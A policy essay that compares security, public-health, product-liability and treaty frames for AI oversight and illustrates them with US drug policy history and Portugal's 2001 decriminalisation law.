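# How the Framing of AI Risk Shapes Which Oversight Tools Get Built

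## What a problem frame is and how it can steer the choice of tools

A problem frame is a way of describing a public problem that defines the harm, who or what causes it, and what kind of remedy fits. Scholars of politics and communication use the idea to explain why governments facing much the same facts pass quite different laws. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators, judges and companies are still choosing their oversight tools, the technical or legal means of watching, testing or restraining AI systems and the people who make them. Some of those involved describe AI risk as a security threat, while others describe it as a public-health problem, a defective product, or a weapon that states should control by treaty.

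In a hypothetical case, a company releases an AI model that finds software flaws better than most human experts. A criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital turns ambulances away for nine days. The company had tested the model before release and knew how good it was at this kind of work.

An intelligence officer who hears of the break-in sees an attack and blames the gang and whichever government shelters it. The officer wants to find out early, and in secret, which models could help such people, and then keep those models away from them. A public-health official first asks how many other hospitals run the same unpatched software, how many have had break-ins that they never reported, and which cheap precautions would have kept the ambulances coming. She may never ask who the attackers were. No court can reach the attackers, so the hospital's lawyer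 sues the company, which has money, an address and a file of test results, and sold the model anyway. The lawyer wants damages and hopes the suit will make the next company think harder before a release. An arms-control negotiator considers the company's competitors abroad, one of which may have an equally good model within months, and concludes that only an agreement between states could hold such models back, provided each side can check that the others keep it.

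A country can do all of this at once. But the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of American press coverage and found that the public tends to focus on one image of an issue at a time, even though every policy has several. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for what became a standard book on the subject, adds that when the dominant image changes, the policy often changes too.

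Three technical terms come up often in arguments over these remedies. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it.

### Entman's definition

Researchers had mostly used the word "frame" casually before the communication scholar Robert Entman proposed a stricter definition in *Framing* (1993). He defined framing as picking out some aspects of a situation and making them more salient (easier to notice, understand or remember) in a way that promotes a particular view of it. A complete frame includes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement of whoever caused it, and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news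 during the Cold War. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, traced them to communist rebels, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and endorsed US support for the other side.

In the hospital case, too, the officer, the health official, the lawyer and the negotiator agree on every fact but disagree on all four of Entman's points.

Entman added two cautions that people who write about framing often forget. Many texts do only one or two of the four jobs, and a frame in a text may have no effect on readers, because they bring frames of their own. In *Narrative Frames*, Daniel Stone (2026) reviewed how studies of political metaphor use the term and found that different fields still define it in competing ways, so some writers credit frames with effects that the underlying theory does not support.

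### From a description to a tool

If a frame does steer the choice of tools, it probably does so through a series of smaller choices. People accept a description of the problem that implies who or what is to blame. That influences which body becomes the lead agency, with authority over the problem, such as a police force, health department, court or treaty organisation. The agency measures what it knows how to measure, builds a tool to match, and leaves everything else unwatched. Any of these steps could fail, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

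The political scientist Deborah Stone has a well-known theory of how describing a problem assigns blame for it. She argued that people in politics fight over causal stories, which are accounts of who or what caused a harm and whether it was intended. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* describes her four kinds. In an accidental story, the cause is fate or nature, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly did harm, as when cigarette makers kept selling after they had evidence that smoking was dangerous. In an inadvertent story, a well-meant action had bad side effects. For example, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 aimed to close achievement gaps between American pupils, but schools responded by teaching to the test and neglecting art, history and music. In a mechanical story, the cause is something that has no will of its own but that people have designed,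 programmed or trained to produce certain results.

That last description fits an AI model almost word for word, but it leaves open whether the "person behind the machine" was the engineer who trained the model or the criminal who gave it instructions. The intelligence officer attributes what happened to the gang's intent. The lawyer attributes it to the company's intent, or at least its neglect. The health official's explanation is closer to inadvertence, with busy hospitals putting off their software updates.

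People fight over which of these stories to accept because the choice has consequences. Deborah Stone, quoted in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015), called such conflicts "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". For example, people long blamed accidents at work on careless workers and road deaths on careless drivers. Several studies then shifted the blame to employers and car manufacturers, and public policy moved in the same direction, according to the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011).

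A problem frame does not always steer the choice of tools. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage after the arrival of the measles vaccine, found that journalists told three of Stone's stories. At first they described measles as an accident of nature that a vaccine could now prevent. Later they said it persisted because some people did not understand vaccination and some politicians cut budgets without foreseeing the result. Later still, they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated inadvertent stories with liberals and intentional ones with conservatives, so the coverage drifted in a conservative direction. Vaccination policy went the other way, with a growing federal role and more local power to require the vaccine. Nobody could have predicted the policy from the story. The mismatch may lie more in the labels "liberal" and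 "conservative" than in the policies, though, since a vaccine requirement is a fairly natural response to people who refuse vaccines on purpose.

### How a problem changes hands

The link from culprit to agency has the most history behind it. Baumgartner and Jones study policy images, which are the ways people understand and discuss an issue, and venues, which are the institutions with authority to decide it. A small group of officials and interested companies can keep control of a policy for decades if they keep one image dominant and other institutions out. This is easier if the subject looks technical or dull. Their opponents go venue shopping, which means they look for a committee, court or level of government more receptive to a different image.

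Civilian nuclear power is the main case. In 1955 Americans expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Their enthusiasm brought public money, but public attention then faded, leaving the details to industry experts, the Atomic Energy Commission and a few committees of Congress. From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists used public hearings on reactor licences to raise safety concerns. By the 1970s unfavourable press articles were starting to outnumber favourable ones, and more committees of Congress were taking an interest, most of them hostile. Within two decades much of the public had come to see nuclear power as a hazard rather than a source of cheap electricity, and the officials who had run the programme undisturbed had to share control of it.

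Tobacco is a simpler example. Cairney notes that governments restrict smoking when they see it as a health issue and support the tobacco industry when they see it as an economic one.

But the choice of institution can also shape the frame. Activists who go venue shopping often have the venue in mind first and fit the image to it. Baumgartner and Jones describe a loop in which a new image draws in new institutions, which then bring further images. So frames could be mostly justifications for what an agency already wanted to do. Survey experiments do find that wording can change which policy people prefer, but legislatures may not respond the same way.

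Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for when an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies exceptional powers or secrecy. This partly happened to the internet. For more than a decade the US military described it as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, credits this description with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and building support for the creation of US Cyber Command. Another metaphor for the internet, the "information superhighway", suggested public infrastructure under federal regulation.

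### What the agency counts, and what it misses

Once an agency has a problem, it has to measure it, and the choice of measure can change what counts as the problem. Cairney takes an example from Deborah Stone. In American civil-rights law, proof of discrimination used to require evidence that a particular person meant to discriminate. Later, statistics were enough if they proved that a selection process could not have produced its results by chance. This changed the causal story, because discrimination was now attributed to the process instead of a person. In another case, British governments from the 1980s counted people as unemployed only if they claimed unemployment benefit, and then narrowed the conditions for claiming it.

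These examples show that a new measure can change policy. They are weaker evidence that a new agency brings a new measure with it, though it probably does. A court asks what happened to one injured person and what the manufacturer knew. That wouldn't tell an epidemiologist enough about the risk, because she needs a rate, which also depends on the cases in which nobody sued.

Tools tend to outlast the public mood that produced them. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public attention to a problem rises in alarm and enthusiasm, falls when people see what a solution would cost, and moves on to something else. The organisations that governments set up at the peak remain. People took about twenty years to recognise the costs of nuclear power, and by then the programme was too far advanced to reverse easily. Opponents of pesticides needed about ten years to break down the arrangements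 that post-war enthusiasm had produced. If AI follows this pattern, the frame that happens to dominate in the few years when governments build their first institutions will matter for much longer.

The hardest link to study is what goes unwatched, because few people were looking at it. Entman thought a frame's omissions might matter as much as its contents, and gave the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Politicians argued hard over whether to go to war at once or to try sanctions first, with war likely later. Almost none argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore did not treat negotiation as news, so it won too few supporters to put pressure on politicians to take it up.

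An agency's data can reinforce its problem frame in the same way. If a government tests frontier models only for how they could help terrorists, it will learn about that risk but nothing about how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a depressed teenager. When someone later proposes spending money on the risk to teenagers, officials can truthfully reply that they have no evidence of a problem.

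### Metaphors for AI

People often frame AI through metaphor, borrowing the frame of something older and more familiar. Maas distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can affect technology policy.

Metaphors first matter when a technology is being invented. In the early 2000s, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors had cancelled its own. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologists discouraged work on thinking machines by condemning cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience and rejecting any likeness between man and machine. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. At the next stage, when researchers study a technology's effects, a metaphor influences which disciplines take part. Lawyers, for instance, took more interest in software once people had compared code to legal text.

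At the third stage, a metaphor can put an issue on the political agenda or keep it off. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasized the injuries these weapons cause, which helped their campaigns for a ban. Talk of "killer robots" has helped the campaign against autonomous weapons less. The fourth stage is policymaking. Lawmakers who call AI systems "products" will naturally turn to product-safety law. According to Maas, that law may not cover risks that arise while a developer is still building a system, and it is poorly suited to damage to fundamental rights that doesn't look like consumer harm. Proposals for international AI bodies also draw comparisons, either with the nuclear inspectorate or with the climate-science panel.

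Framing can also affect how statutes and courts are used. Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement described the systems as collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Critics replied that the systems store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Measuring a painting, unlike making a collage from it, does not infringe copyright.

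Maas's examples come from many fields and suggest that metaphors can influence outcomes. However, they are drawn from a literature review, which collects other people's claims of influence and does not test how much of each outcome the metaphor explains. Maas himself says that a metaphor's influence is neither absolute nor irrevocable.

Maas's atlas of 55 analogies for AI is also useful as a record of what people have compared AI to. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has, and notes what each would bring to a policymaker's attention. AI as a product brings up procurement and safety rules. AI as a weapon brings up proliferation, traceability and terrorist attacks, and AI as a strategic asset brings up races between states. Even "frontier", in "frontier model", faintly suggests a wild place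 with little law. The atlas has no entry for AI as an epidemic or a public-health problem; the nearest is AI as a "societal pollutant", a toxin in the supply of information. Maas does not claim that his list is complete, but the gap fits the fact that the health frame for AI has had fewer advocates than the other three.

### Four frames side by side

The table sets out the four frames as they apply to AI, in their pure forms.

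| Frame | Harm | Culprit | Lead agency | What the agency measures | Typical tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security threat | Attacks that an AI model makes easier | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Intelligence, defence or police agency | Dangerous capabilities of models | Evaluations, often secret; limits on access |
| Public-health problem | Injuries across a population | Conditions of exposure; seldom a villain | Health department or monitoring body | Number, rate and severity of AI incidents | Incident reporting; harm reduction |
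| Defective product | Injury to a user or bystander | The maker or seller | Court or consumer regulator | The defect, the injury, what the maker knew | Product-liability lawsuit; warnings; redesign |
| Weapon under treaty | An arms race, or a war that it brings on | States that race one another | Treaty organisation | Chips, compute and large training runs | Agreed limits with verification |

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Harm reduction is the public-health approach of making an activity less damaging, on the assumption that it will continue. Under product liability law, a maker or seller pays for an injury caused by a defective product or a missing warning. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

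Real policies mix these frames. The security and treaty frames are especially easy to confuse because people who hold either one worry about dangerous capabilities and foreign rivals. But they want nearly opposite things from oversight. A security agency can act alone and prefers to keep what it learns secret, while a treaty requires the rival's consent and enough disclosure for each side to trust the other.

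People who work on AI governance use other frames as well. Some see the subject as innovation policy, in which governments pay for safer technology much as they subsidised solar panels. Others see it as political economy and focus on who gains and who loses income and power from automation. Still others focus on competition between great powers or on consumer welfare. The four frames in the table have the advantage of a track record outside AI. For example, governments have treated drugs as a problem for police and soldiers, for doctors, for courts hearing claims against manufacturers, and for treaty bodies, and much is known about what happened in each case.

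Drug abuse is also a useful example because hardly anyone defends it in public. Baumgartner and Jones discuss it, together with child abuse, under the heading "Politics without Opponents". Even so, policy on drug abuse has ranged from education and treatment to criminalisation. AI has many open defenders who can point to real benefits, so arguments about it will be messier.

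## Heroin, crack and opioids in the United States: crime, war or disease

At the start of the twentieth century, most Americans could buy morphine or cocaine from a pharmacist without a prescription. Many people with an opiate habit had acquired it from a doctor, and doctors tended to see it as a medical misfortune. The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914, which Congress passed partly to meet a treaty commitment, required anyone who imported, made, sold or dispensed opiates or cocaine to register with the Treasury, pay a small annual tax and keep records. It did not openly reject the medical view of the habit, and doctors could still supply patients in the course of their professional practice.

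The act did not mention addiction, so tax officials had to decide what counted as professional practice. They decided that a doctor who kept an addicted patient supplied, with no plan to end the habit, was just selling drugs. In *Webb v. United States* (1919) the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Webb was a poor defendant for the medical side, a Memphis doctor who charged fifty cents a prescription and wrote thousands of them in less than a year. But the ruling covered careful doctors too. About forty cities opened clinics for patients whose doctors had dropped them. The Treasury pressured the cities, and nearly all the clinics had closed by the middle of the 1920s.

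The Court later softened its position in *Linder v. United States* (1925). It overturned the conviction of a Spokane doctor who had given four tablets to a government informer, and it described addicted people as diseased and proper subjects for medical treatment. The decision made little difference, because federal agents kept to the earlier rulings and few doctors would risk prison to challenge them. Although the Court had accepted the disease frame, the enforcement system stayed in place for another forty years.

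Race was part of the argument from the beginning. In the National Academies' workshop record *Assessing American Drug Policies* (2023), Kassandra Frederique argues that American drug laws have always targeted people of colour. Her organisation, the Drug Policy Alliance, opposes criminal penalties for drug use. She recalls a 1914 *New York Times* headline that called Black cocaine users "fiends" and a "new southern menace". The Harrison Act only partly fits her claim, because many of the patients who lost their supply were white.

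### Nixon's offensive and the methadone clinic

In the mid-1960s two doctors in New York, Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander, began giving heroin users a daily dose of methadone. Methadone is an opioid that acts on the same brain receptors as heroin, but slowly, so one dose by mouth holds off withdrawal for about a day and a patient who is used to it feels little high. The Treasury had previously prosecuted doctors for this practice, known as maintenance.

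On 17 June 1971 President Richard Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one" and announced "a new, all-out offensive" against it. The same day he set up a White House office to coordinate treatment and prevention. He chose Jerome Jaffe, a psychiatrist who had built up methadone clinics in Illinois, to run it. For the next few years the federal government spent more on treatment and prevention than on drug enforcement, and methadone programmes took on tens of thousands of patients.

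*Roadmap for Anti Racism First Unwind the War on Drugs Now* (2023), a law article, directly connects Nixon, who started the war on drugs, to Ronald Reagan, who militarised it, and then to the harsh crack sentences of 1986. The connection is real, but Nixon's budget does not fit it neatly, because it funded clinics, while the speeches of 1971 alone would have led someone to expect soldiers and prisons.

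The methadone clinics were also meant to reduce crime. Heroin users stole to pay for the drug, and officials in Washington, DC, credited a local methadone programme with helping to bring crime down. The White House also worried about addicted soldiers coming home from Vietnam, but the government funded the treatment largely to reduce burglaries, and that aim had a lasting effect on the rules.

### Methadone and buprenorphine

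Some of the methadone soon reached the illegal market, and some people died from it. Congress responded with the Narcotic Addict Treatment Act of 1974, which required any practitioner who dispensed an opioid to treat addiction to obtain a separate registration every year from the Attorney General. In practice, this meant registering with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency then less than a year old. Health officials set the treatment standards, and the DEA set the rules on security and record-keeping.

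In practice this confined methadone treatment to special clinics. A new patient typically came in six or seven days a week and swallowed the dose while a nurse watched. Patients gave urine samples, attended counselling and earned the right to take doses home through months of good behaviour. The treatment was a considerable burden for someone with a job across town or no car.

Yet a doctor with an ordinary DEA registration could prescribe methadone tablets for back pain, and the patient could collect a month's supply from a pharmacy. The extra rules applied only when methadone was used to treat addiction, so the drug's danger cannot fully explain them.

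Buprenorphine, the second medicine, is a partial opioid. It attaches to the same receptors but activates them less, and above a certain dose its effect on breathing levels off, which makes a fatal overdose much less likely. Manufacturers usually combine it with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, to discourage people from injecting it. The Drug Addiction Treatment Act of 2000 allowed ordinary doctors to prescribe such medicines for addiction if they obtained a waiver from the 1974 rules. The Food and Drug Administration approved buprenorphine for this use in 2002.

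| Subject of the rule | Methadone for addiction | Buprenorphine for addiction under the waiver | Main frame behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Specially registered clinic | Ordinary doctor's office | Crime for methadone, health for buprenorphine |
| Taking the dose | Mostly under supervision at first | At home, from a pharmacy | Crime for methadone, health for buprenorphine |
| Counselling | Part of the programme | Doctor must be able to refer patients | Health |
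| Number of patients | No federal cap per doctor | 30 per doctor at first, later up to 100 and then 275 | Crime |
| DEA's role | Separate yearly registration | Special prescriber number; inspection of records | Crime |

The frames sometimes overlap. Supervised doses also protect new patients, who can die if the dose rises too fast, and the training that doctors needed for the waiver had an obvious medical purpose. But the cap on how many patients a doctor could treat is hard to defend on health grounds. No comparable cap applied to doctors who prescribed oxycodone, the painkiller many of these patients had become dependent on. The cap makes more sense as a guard against doctors selling prescriptions in bulk, as the Treasury had accused Webb of doing.

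The two regimes differ partly because buprenorphine is safer than methadone, but race may also be a reason. In a 2012 comparison of the two medicines, Helena Hansen and Samuel Roberts argued that the government had used methadone to reduce crime in Black and Latino city neighbourhoods, and had introduced buprenorphine as health care for white patients, who faced less stigma. Before the 2000 act, federal health officials told Congress that methadone clinics, which were mostly in cities, were a poor fit for addiction that was spreading to the suburbs. That remark was probably partly about race and partly about distance.

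Congress abolished the waiver for prescribing buprenorphine in the 2023 spending law, so any clinician with an ordinary DEA registration for drugs of this class can now prescribe it. More clinicians did so over the following year, but the number of patients hardly changed. Doctors and pharmacists may have come to see these patients as trouble because of twenty years of special rules. Patients still had to get methadone for addiction through the clinics, although health officials in 2024 let them take home more doses, and sooner.

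### Crack and the 100-to-1 ratio

Crack is a smokable form of cocaine. It spread through American cities in the mid-1980s, along with a good deal of violence between dealers, and Congress wrote the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 in a hurry. Under the act, a dealer caught with 5 grams of crack faced at least five years in prison, the same minimum as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio of 100 to 1. Two years later Congress added a five-year minimum for merely possessing more than 5 grams of crack, a penalty it applied to no other drug.

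At the same National Academies workshop, the economist Peter Reuter pointed out that crack and powder cocaine are almost identical chemically. Participants also heard that most crack users were white, while Black people were more likely to be convicted of crack offences. Smoking cocaine delivers it to the brain faster than snorting it, and crack users developed problems sooner. That might justify some difference in sentencing, but hardly a hundredfold one.

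The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (2023) records that the US Sentencing Commission recommended changing the law's crack thresholds in 1995, 1997 and 2002, but that bills to reduce the ratio failed repeatedly between 1993 and 2009. In 2010 Congress cut the ratio to 18-to-1 and dropped the special minimum for possession, and in 2018 it extended the change to people already in prison, according to the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank. A bill to remove the remaining gap passed the House in 2021 by 361 votes to 66 but stalled in the Senate, according to Princeton SPIA (2024), the university's school of public affairs. At a U.S. Senate hearing half a century after Nixon's announcement, a senator who had voted for the 1986 law called that vote "one of the worst votes I ever cast" and described addiction as a disease.

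Crack sentencing is an unusually clear example of a tool that remained in place after the frame behind it had faded. The original sentencing ratio lasted twenty-four years, although the panic of 1986 lasted only a few. Changing it required legislators to vote for lower sentences for drug dealers, which few were eager to do even after they had changed their minds about addiction.

### Prescription opioids in the news and in Congress

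American doctors began prescribing opioid painkillers far more freely in the late 1990s, and deaths climbed. The evidence suggests that the shift from treating crack as a crime to treating opioids as a disease was slower and patchier than is commonly said.

*Criminal Activity or Treatable Health Condition?* (McGinty and colleagues, 2015) analysed 673 newspaper and television stories about painkiller abuse from 1998 to 2012. About half mentioned a solution. Of those, 64% mentioned law enforcement, 41% mentioned prevention and only 3% mentioned expanding treatment. One story mentioned harm reduction, and none mentioned laws to support the use of naloxone to reverse overdoses. Of the stories that gave a cause, 57% blamed illegal dealing and 8% blamed drug companies for hiding the risks, although the companies later became the main defendants in lawsuits. Two thirds of the stories that portrayed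 an individual user showed that person breaking the law.

Among stories that included a solution, the share that cited law enforcement fell from 70% to 57% over those fifteen years, while the share that cited prevention rose from 10% to 55%. A follow-up published in 2019 found that treatment, harm reduction and prevention had become the most commonly mentioned solutions.

The dates don't fit well with any theory in which the press adopts a frame and Congress follows. In 2000, Congress allowed doctors to treat addiction in their offices, at the end of the period in which 70% of those stories mentioned the police. Health officials and a few interested legislators seem to have brought about this change without a shift in the public frame, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect for a dull, technical subject.

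The best evidence on Congress itself comes from *Treatment Versus Punishment* (Kim, Morgan and Nyhan, 2021), which covered 1,243 legislators. The study classified drug bills introduced in the House of Representatives from 1983 to 2016 as either prevention and treatment or punishment, and matched them with death records for each member's district. It compared each legislator's behaviour across years, so lasting differences of party or temperament could not produce the result. It also accounted for changes that affected a whole region in a given year.

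In the crack years, taken here as 1983 to 1995, members of Congress were more likely to sponsor punishment bills than treatment bills. Sponsorship of punishment bills peaked in 1989, when 30 members introduced them. Treatment bills did not pull ahead until the mid-2010s. The number of deaths cannot explain the alarm over crack, since opioids and cocaine killed nearly the same number of people in those years. The share of Americans who named drugs as the country's most important problem fell from 64% in 1989 to 2% in December 2018, even though far more people were dying from drugs by then.

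When more people died of opioids in a district, its representative became more likely to sponsor a treatment bill the next year. A rise in opioid deaths that was large for that district added 1.5 percentage points to a base rate of 1.1%. A similar rise in deaths of white drug users added 1.3 points. Deaths from cocaine and deaths of Black users brought no such increase. Sponsorship of punishment bills did not follow local deaths, whatever the drug or the victim's race, so the crackdown on crack was probably a response to something other than deaths in members' own districts.

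Kim and colleagues' study left out bills aimed at dealers, although much of the harshness in the opioid years fell on them. About twenty states have laws that let prosecutors bring homicide charges against someone who supplied a fatal dose, the Boston Review reports, and the accused is often a friend or relative who was using drugs with the victim. Members of Congress also became more willing to cosponsor punitive bills as opioid deaths rose.

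Even the main treatment law of the period combined medical and criminal approaches. El-Sabawi, in *Defining the Opioid Epidemic*, notes that the Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act of 2016 passed by 92 votes to 2 in the Senate and 407 to 5 in the House, and that some members explicitly called addiction a disease and not a moral failing. But the act also encouraged states to keep prescription databases, which police could use to find and prosecute doctors. Federal rules at the time allowed public money to pay needle exchange staff but not to buy the needles. Congress also left possession a federal crime, whereas Portugal had decriminalised it in 2001.

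### Race as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation, which needs no theory of frames, is that politicians became kinder once the people dying were white. Kim and colleagues' findings support it. If the country had simply come to see addiction as a disease, cocaine deaths in the 2010s should also have prompted treatment bills, but they did not.

Survey experiments suggest that race and framing together influence whether people see a user's drug problem as an illness. The Harvard Kennedy School describes one in which Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and Michael Hankinson varied the details and photographs in news stories about opioid users. People supported treatment more when the user shared their race. Whether the user had started on heroin or prescribed pills also affected support, because it changed how much people blamed the user. The Niskanen Center's *How race makes us less punitive on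 opioid policy* describes a second set of experiments, on white Americans. Sympathetic stories increased support for treatment, and the increase was larger when the user was white.

Arrests fit the racial account less well. In *A Kinder, Gentler Drug War?*, Beckett and Brydolf-Horwitz (2020) expected white drug users to gain most from any easing of enforcement during the opioid crisis. But drug arrests fell more sharply for Black people, according to the sociology site The Society Pages, although police still arrested them far out of proportion to their share of the population. Beckett and Brydolf-Horwitz think this was probably because police changed where they enforced drug laws, and they found that the drug war as a whole had eased only modestly. The political scientist Marie Gottschalk is even more doubtful, arguing in *Long Live the War on Drugs* (2022) that governments reused the punitive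 tools of earlier drug wars and added new ones.

Two other differences between the crack and painkiller epidemics have little to do with race or rhetoric. Many opioid users got their first pills from a doctor, so there was no street dealer to blame at the start. By the time of the painkiller epidemic, crime had also fallen a long way from its early-1990s level, and public support for long prison sentences had fallen with it.

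### Drugs as a threat to national security

While Congress was moving towards the crack law, the Reagan administration was secretly developing a different frame. The White House's *Narcotics and National Security* (1986), a directive Reagan signed on 8 April, classed the international drug trade as a threat to US security. It mainly described dangers abroad. Traffickers could corrupt or destabilise friendly governments, and insurgents and terrorists could fund themselves from the profits. The directive acknowledged that drugs at home also called for policing and health care, but most of its instructions were for diplomats, soldiers and spies.

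Reagan told the Defense Department and the Attorney General to seek whatever changes in law and regulation would let the armed forces do more against drugs. The forces were to help plan large operations, gather intelligence, join in intercepting shipments and train foreign troops. American aid would depend on a country's willingness to control drugs, and the intelligence agencies would study the links between traffickers, insurgents and terrorists. The health department received no task, and even drug education went to the State Department, for use overseas.

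American troops were already in Bolivia, flying local police to raid cocaine laboratories, when Perl briefed Congress on the directive in July 1986 in *Narcotics Control and the Use of U.S. Military Personnel*. In 1988 Congress made the Defense Department the lead agency for detecting drug shipments by air and sea. The department was an obvious choice because it had radar, ships and aircraft.

It is unclear whether interdiction reduced drug use. Reuter told the National Academies workshop that border seizures raise the price of cocaine in the United States a little, but also mean that more has to leave Colombia for each kilogram that arrives. He thought the second effect was larger. Reuter divides the drug problem into four parts, each suited to a different tool: prevention for young people starting, treatment for dependence, policing for violent markets, and crop control for damage to producing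 countries. On that view, the argument over the right frame is partly mistaken, because a navy that is good at finding boats cannot help a person in withdrawal.

The security frame returned in 2025 with much greater force. President Donald Trump's administration had listed 15 cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations by the time Brookings published *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire*. A terrorist listing lets the government freeze a group's assets and prosecute its supporters, but does not by itself authorise killing anyone. Crozier (2026), in *Trump's novel legal strategy pummels alleged 'narco-terrorists'*, nevertheless traces both a wave of federal charges and the military campaign to these listings. In July 2025 Congress also took the more familiar criminal route, permanently placing chemical relatives of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about fifty times as strong as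 heroin, in the most restricted class of drugs (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025).

On 15 December 2025 Trump declared illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (White House, 2025) instructs prosecutors to seek heavier sentences and the State and Treasury departments to pursue traffickers' money. It tells Homeland Security to track smuggling networks using intelligence meant for countering weapons proliferation. The order also requires the Pentagon and the Attorney General to decide whether to use a statute that lets the military help the Justice Department in emergencies involving such weapons, but it again gives the health department no task.

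Lawyers disagree about how much the order added. Lawfare, a national-security law site, considers it more than symbolic because it invokes that emergency statute, but questions whether fentanyl meets the legal definitions. Jacobson (2025) collected several specialists' views for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One thought the administration might stretch the statute to justify sending troops into cities, although the statute forbids troops to make arrests or take part in searches. Another said the order had no meaning in international law because selling drugs is not an armed attack. A third saw it mostly as a "political hook for military action" that presidents already claimed the power to take. Some years earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Weapons of Mass Destruction* had found that the executive did not appear to need such a legal label to do more about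 fentanyl.

The timing supports the sceptics. In September 2025, American forces began destroying boats that they said were carrying drugs, and they had carried out about two dozen strikes before Trump signed the order, so the label cannot have caused those strikes. The terrorist listings came before the strikes and are a more plausible cause. Venezuela is also an odd target. The administration tied fentanyl to it, but most of the fentanyl in the United States comes through Mexico, from ingredients commonly made in China. Trump put the deaths at up to 300,000 a year, while the official count that Jacobson cites was about 42,000 for all synthetic opioids and had been falling since 2023.

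Brookings describes deep cuts over the same months to federal funding for treatment and harm reduction, along with new obstacles for patients. The security frame may not have caused the cuts, but neither the listings nor the December order gave officials a reason to resist them. In March 2026, national organisations asked Congress to reject new criminal penalties for two more drugs, xylazine and nitazenes, and to fund health services instead, in a letter published by the R Street Institute (2026).

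The strikes have continued despite persistent doubts about their legality (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) objects that the government is using military force to do a law-enforcement job. By 30 November 2026 the military had disclosed 73 strikes that killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Announcing a strike that day, the regional command called the six people killed "narco-terrorists" and gave no names or nationalities. One would expect a military command to count strikes and deaths, but those counts don't show whether fewer Americans are overdosing.

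## Portugal and Oregon: two decriminalisation laws built on a health frame

Portugal in 2001 and Oregon in 2021 removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug, including heroin, and promised treatment instead. Both laws were based on the view that people who use drugs need health care more than prosecution. Selling drugs remained a crime in both places. Portugal's law is still in force, but Oregon restored criminal penalties after three years and seven months.

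### Portugal's Law 30/2000

Heroin spread in Portugal after the dictatorship fell in 1974. By 2000 the country had the second-highest rate of problem heroin use in Europe, according to Rêgo, Oliveira and colleagues in *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* (2021), and shared needles were spreading HIV. A government commission of experts proposed decriminalisation in 1998. By then many people in both the police and the health services thought criminal penalties were making things worse, according to *Was decriminalisation effective in Portugal?* (2024), a review from the Australian university UNSW.

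Portugal's *Lei n.o 30/2000* (*Diário da República*, 2000) makes it an administrative offence, the same legal category as many traffic offences, to use a listed drug, or to buy or possess one for personal use. The amount must be no more than an average person would use in ten days. For cannabis, the limit is 25 grams, or 5 grams of hashish, according to *Non-medical cannabis use*, a review of international policies.

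Police officers who find someone with drugs confiscate the drugs, take the person's name and send a report to a regional panel called a Commission for the Dissuasion of Drug Addiction. The person has to appear before it within 72 hours. Each commission consists of a lawyer chosen by the justice minister and two other members, usually doctors, psychologists or social workers. They interview the person to find out what he takes, where he was taking it, what his financial situation is and, above all, whether he is dependent.

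The outcome depends mostly on that last answer. The commission must suspend a first case if the person is not dependent, normally for up to two years, and closes it if police do not catch him again in that time. A dependent person with no earlier case gets the same suspension if he agrees to treatment, and the clinic then tells the commission every three months whether he is still attending. If he refuses, the commission cannot fine him, presumably because a dependent user would struggle to pay, but it can order him to report regularly to a health service, ban him from certain places, take away his gun licence or bar him from some occupations.

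The health frame did not end coercion. Rêgo and colleagues see an "incurable contradiction" in a health body that exists to process offences and apply sanctions. The new system also drew in more people. The authorities handled an average of about 1,500 cases a year between 1993 and 2000, and about 4,700 a year between 2001 and 2014. Most of these people were not the heroin users Parliament had in mind. In 2019 the commissions classed 90% of the people who came before them as non-dependent, and 83% of those had used cannabis.

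The commissions were only one part of the reform. The national strategy of 1999 had thirteen strands, including a plan to double public spending on prevention and treatment over five years. The number of people in treatment rose from 23,654 in 1998 to 38,532 in 2008, with the largest increase among those treated with methadone and similar medicines. *Open drug scenes*, a comparison of five European cities, describes the commissions as part of a treatment system that was meant to run without waiting lists. The law gave the government 180 days to make the necessary organisational and financial arrangements.

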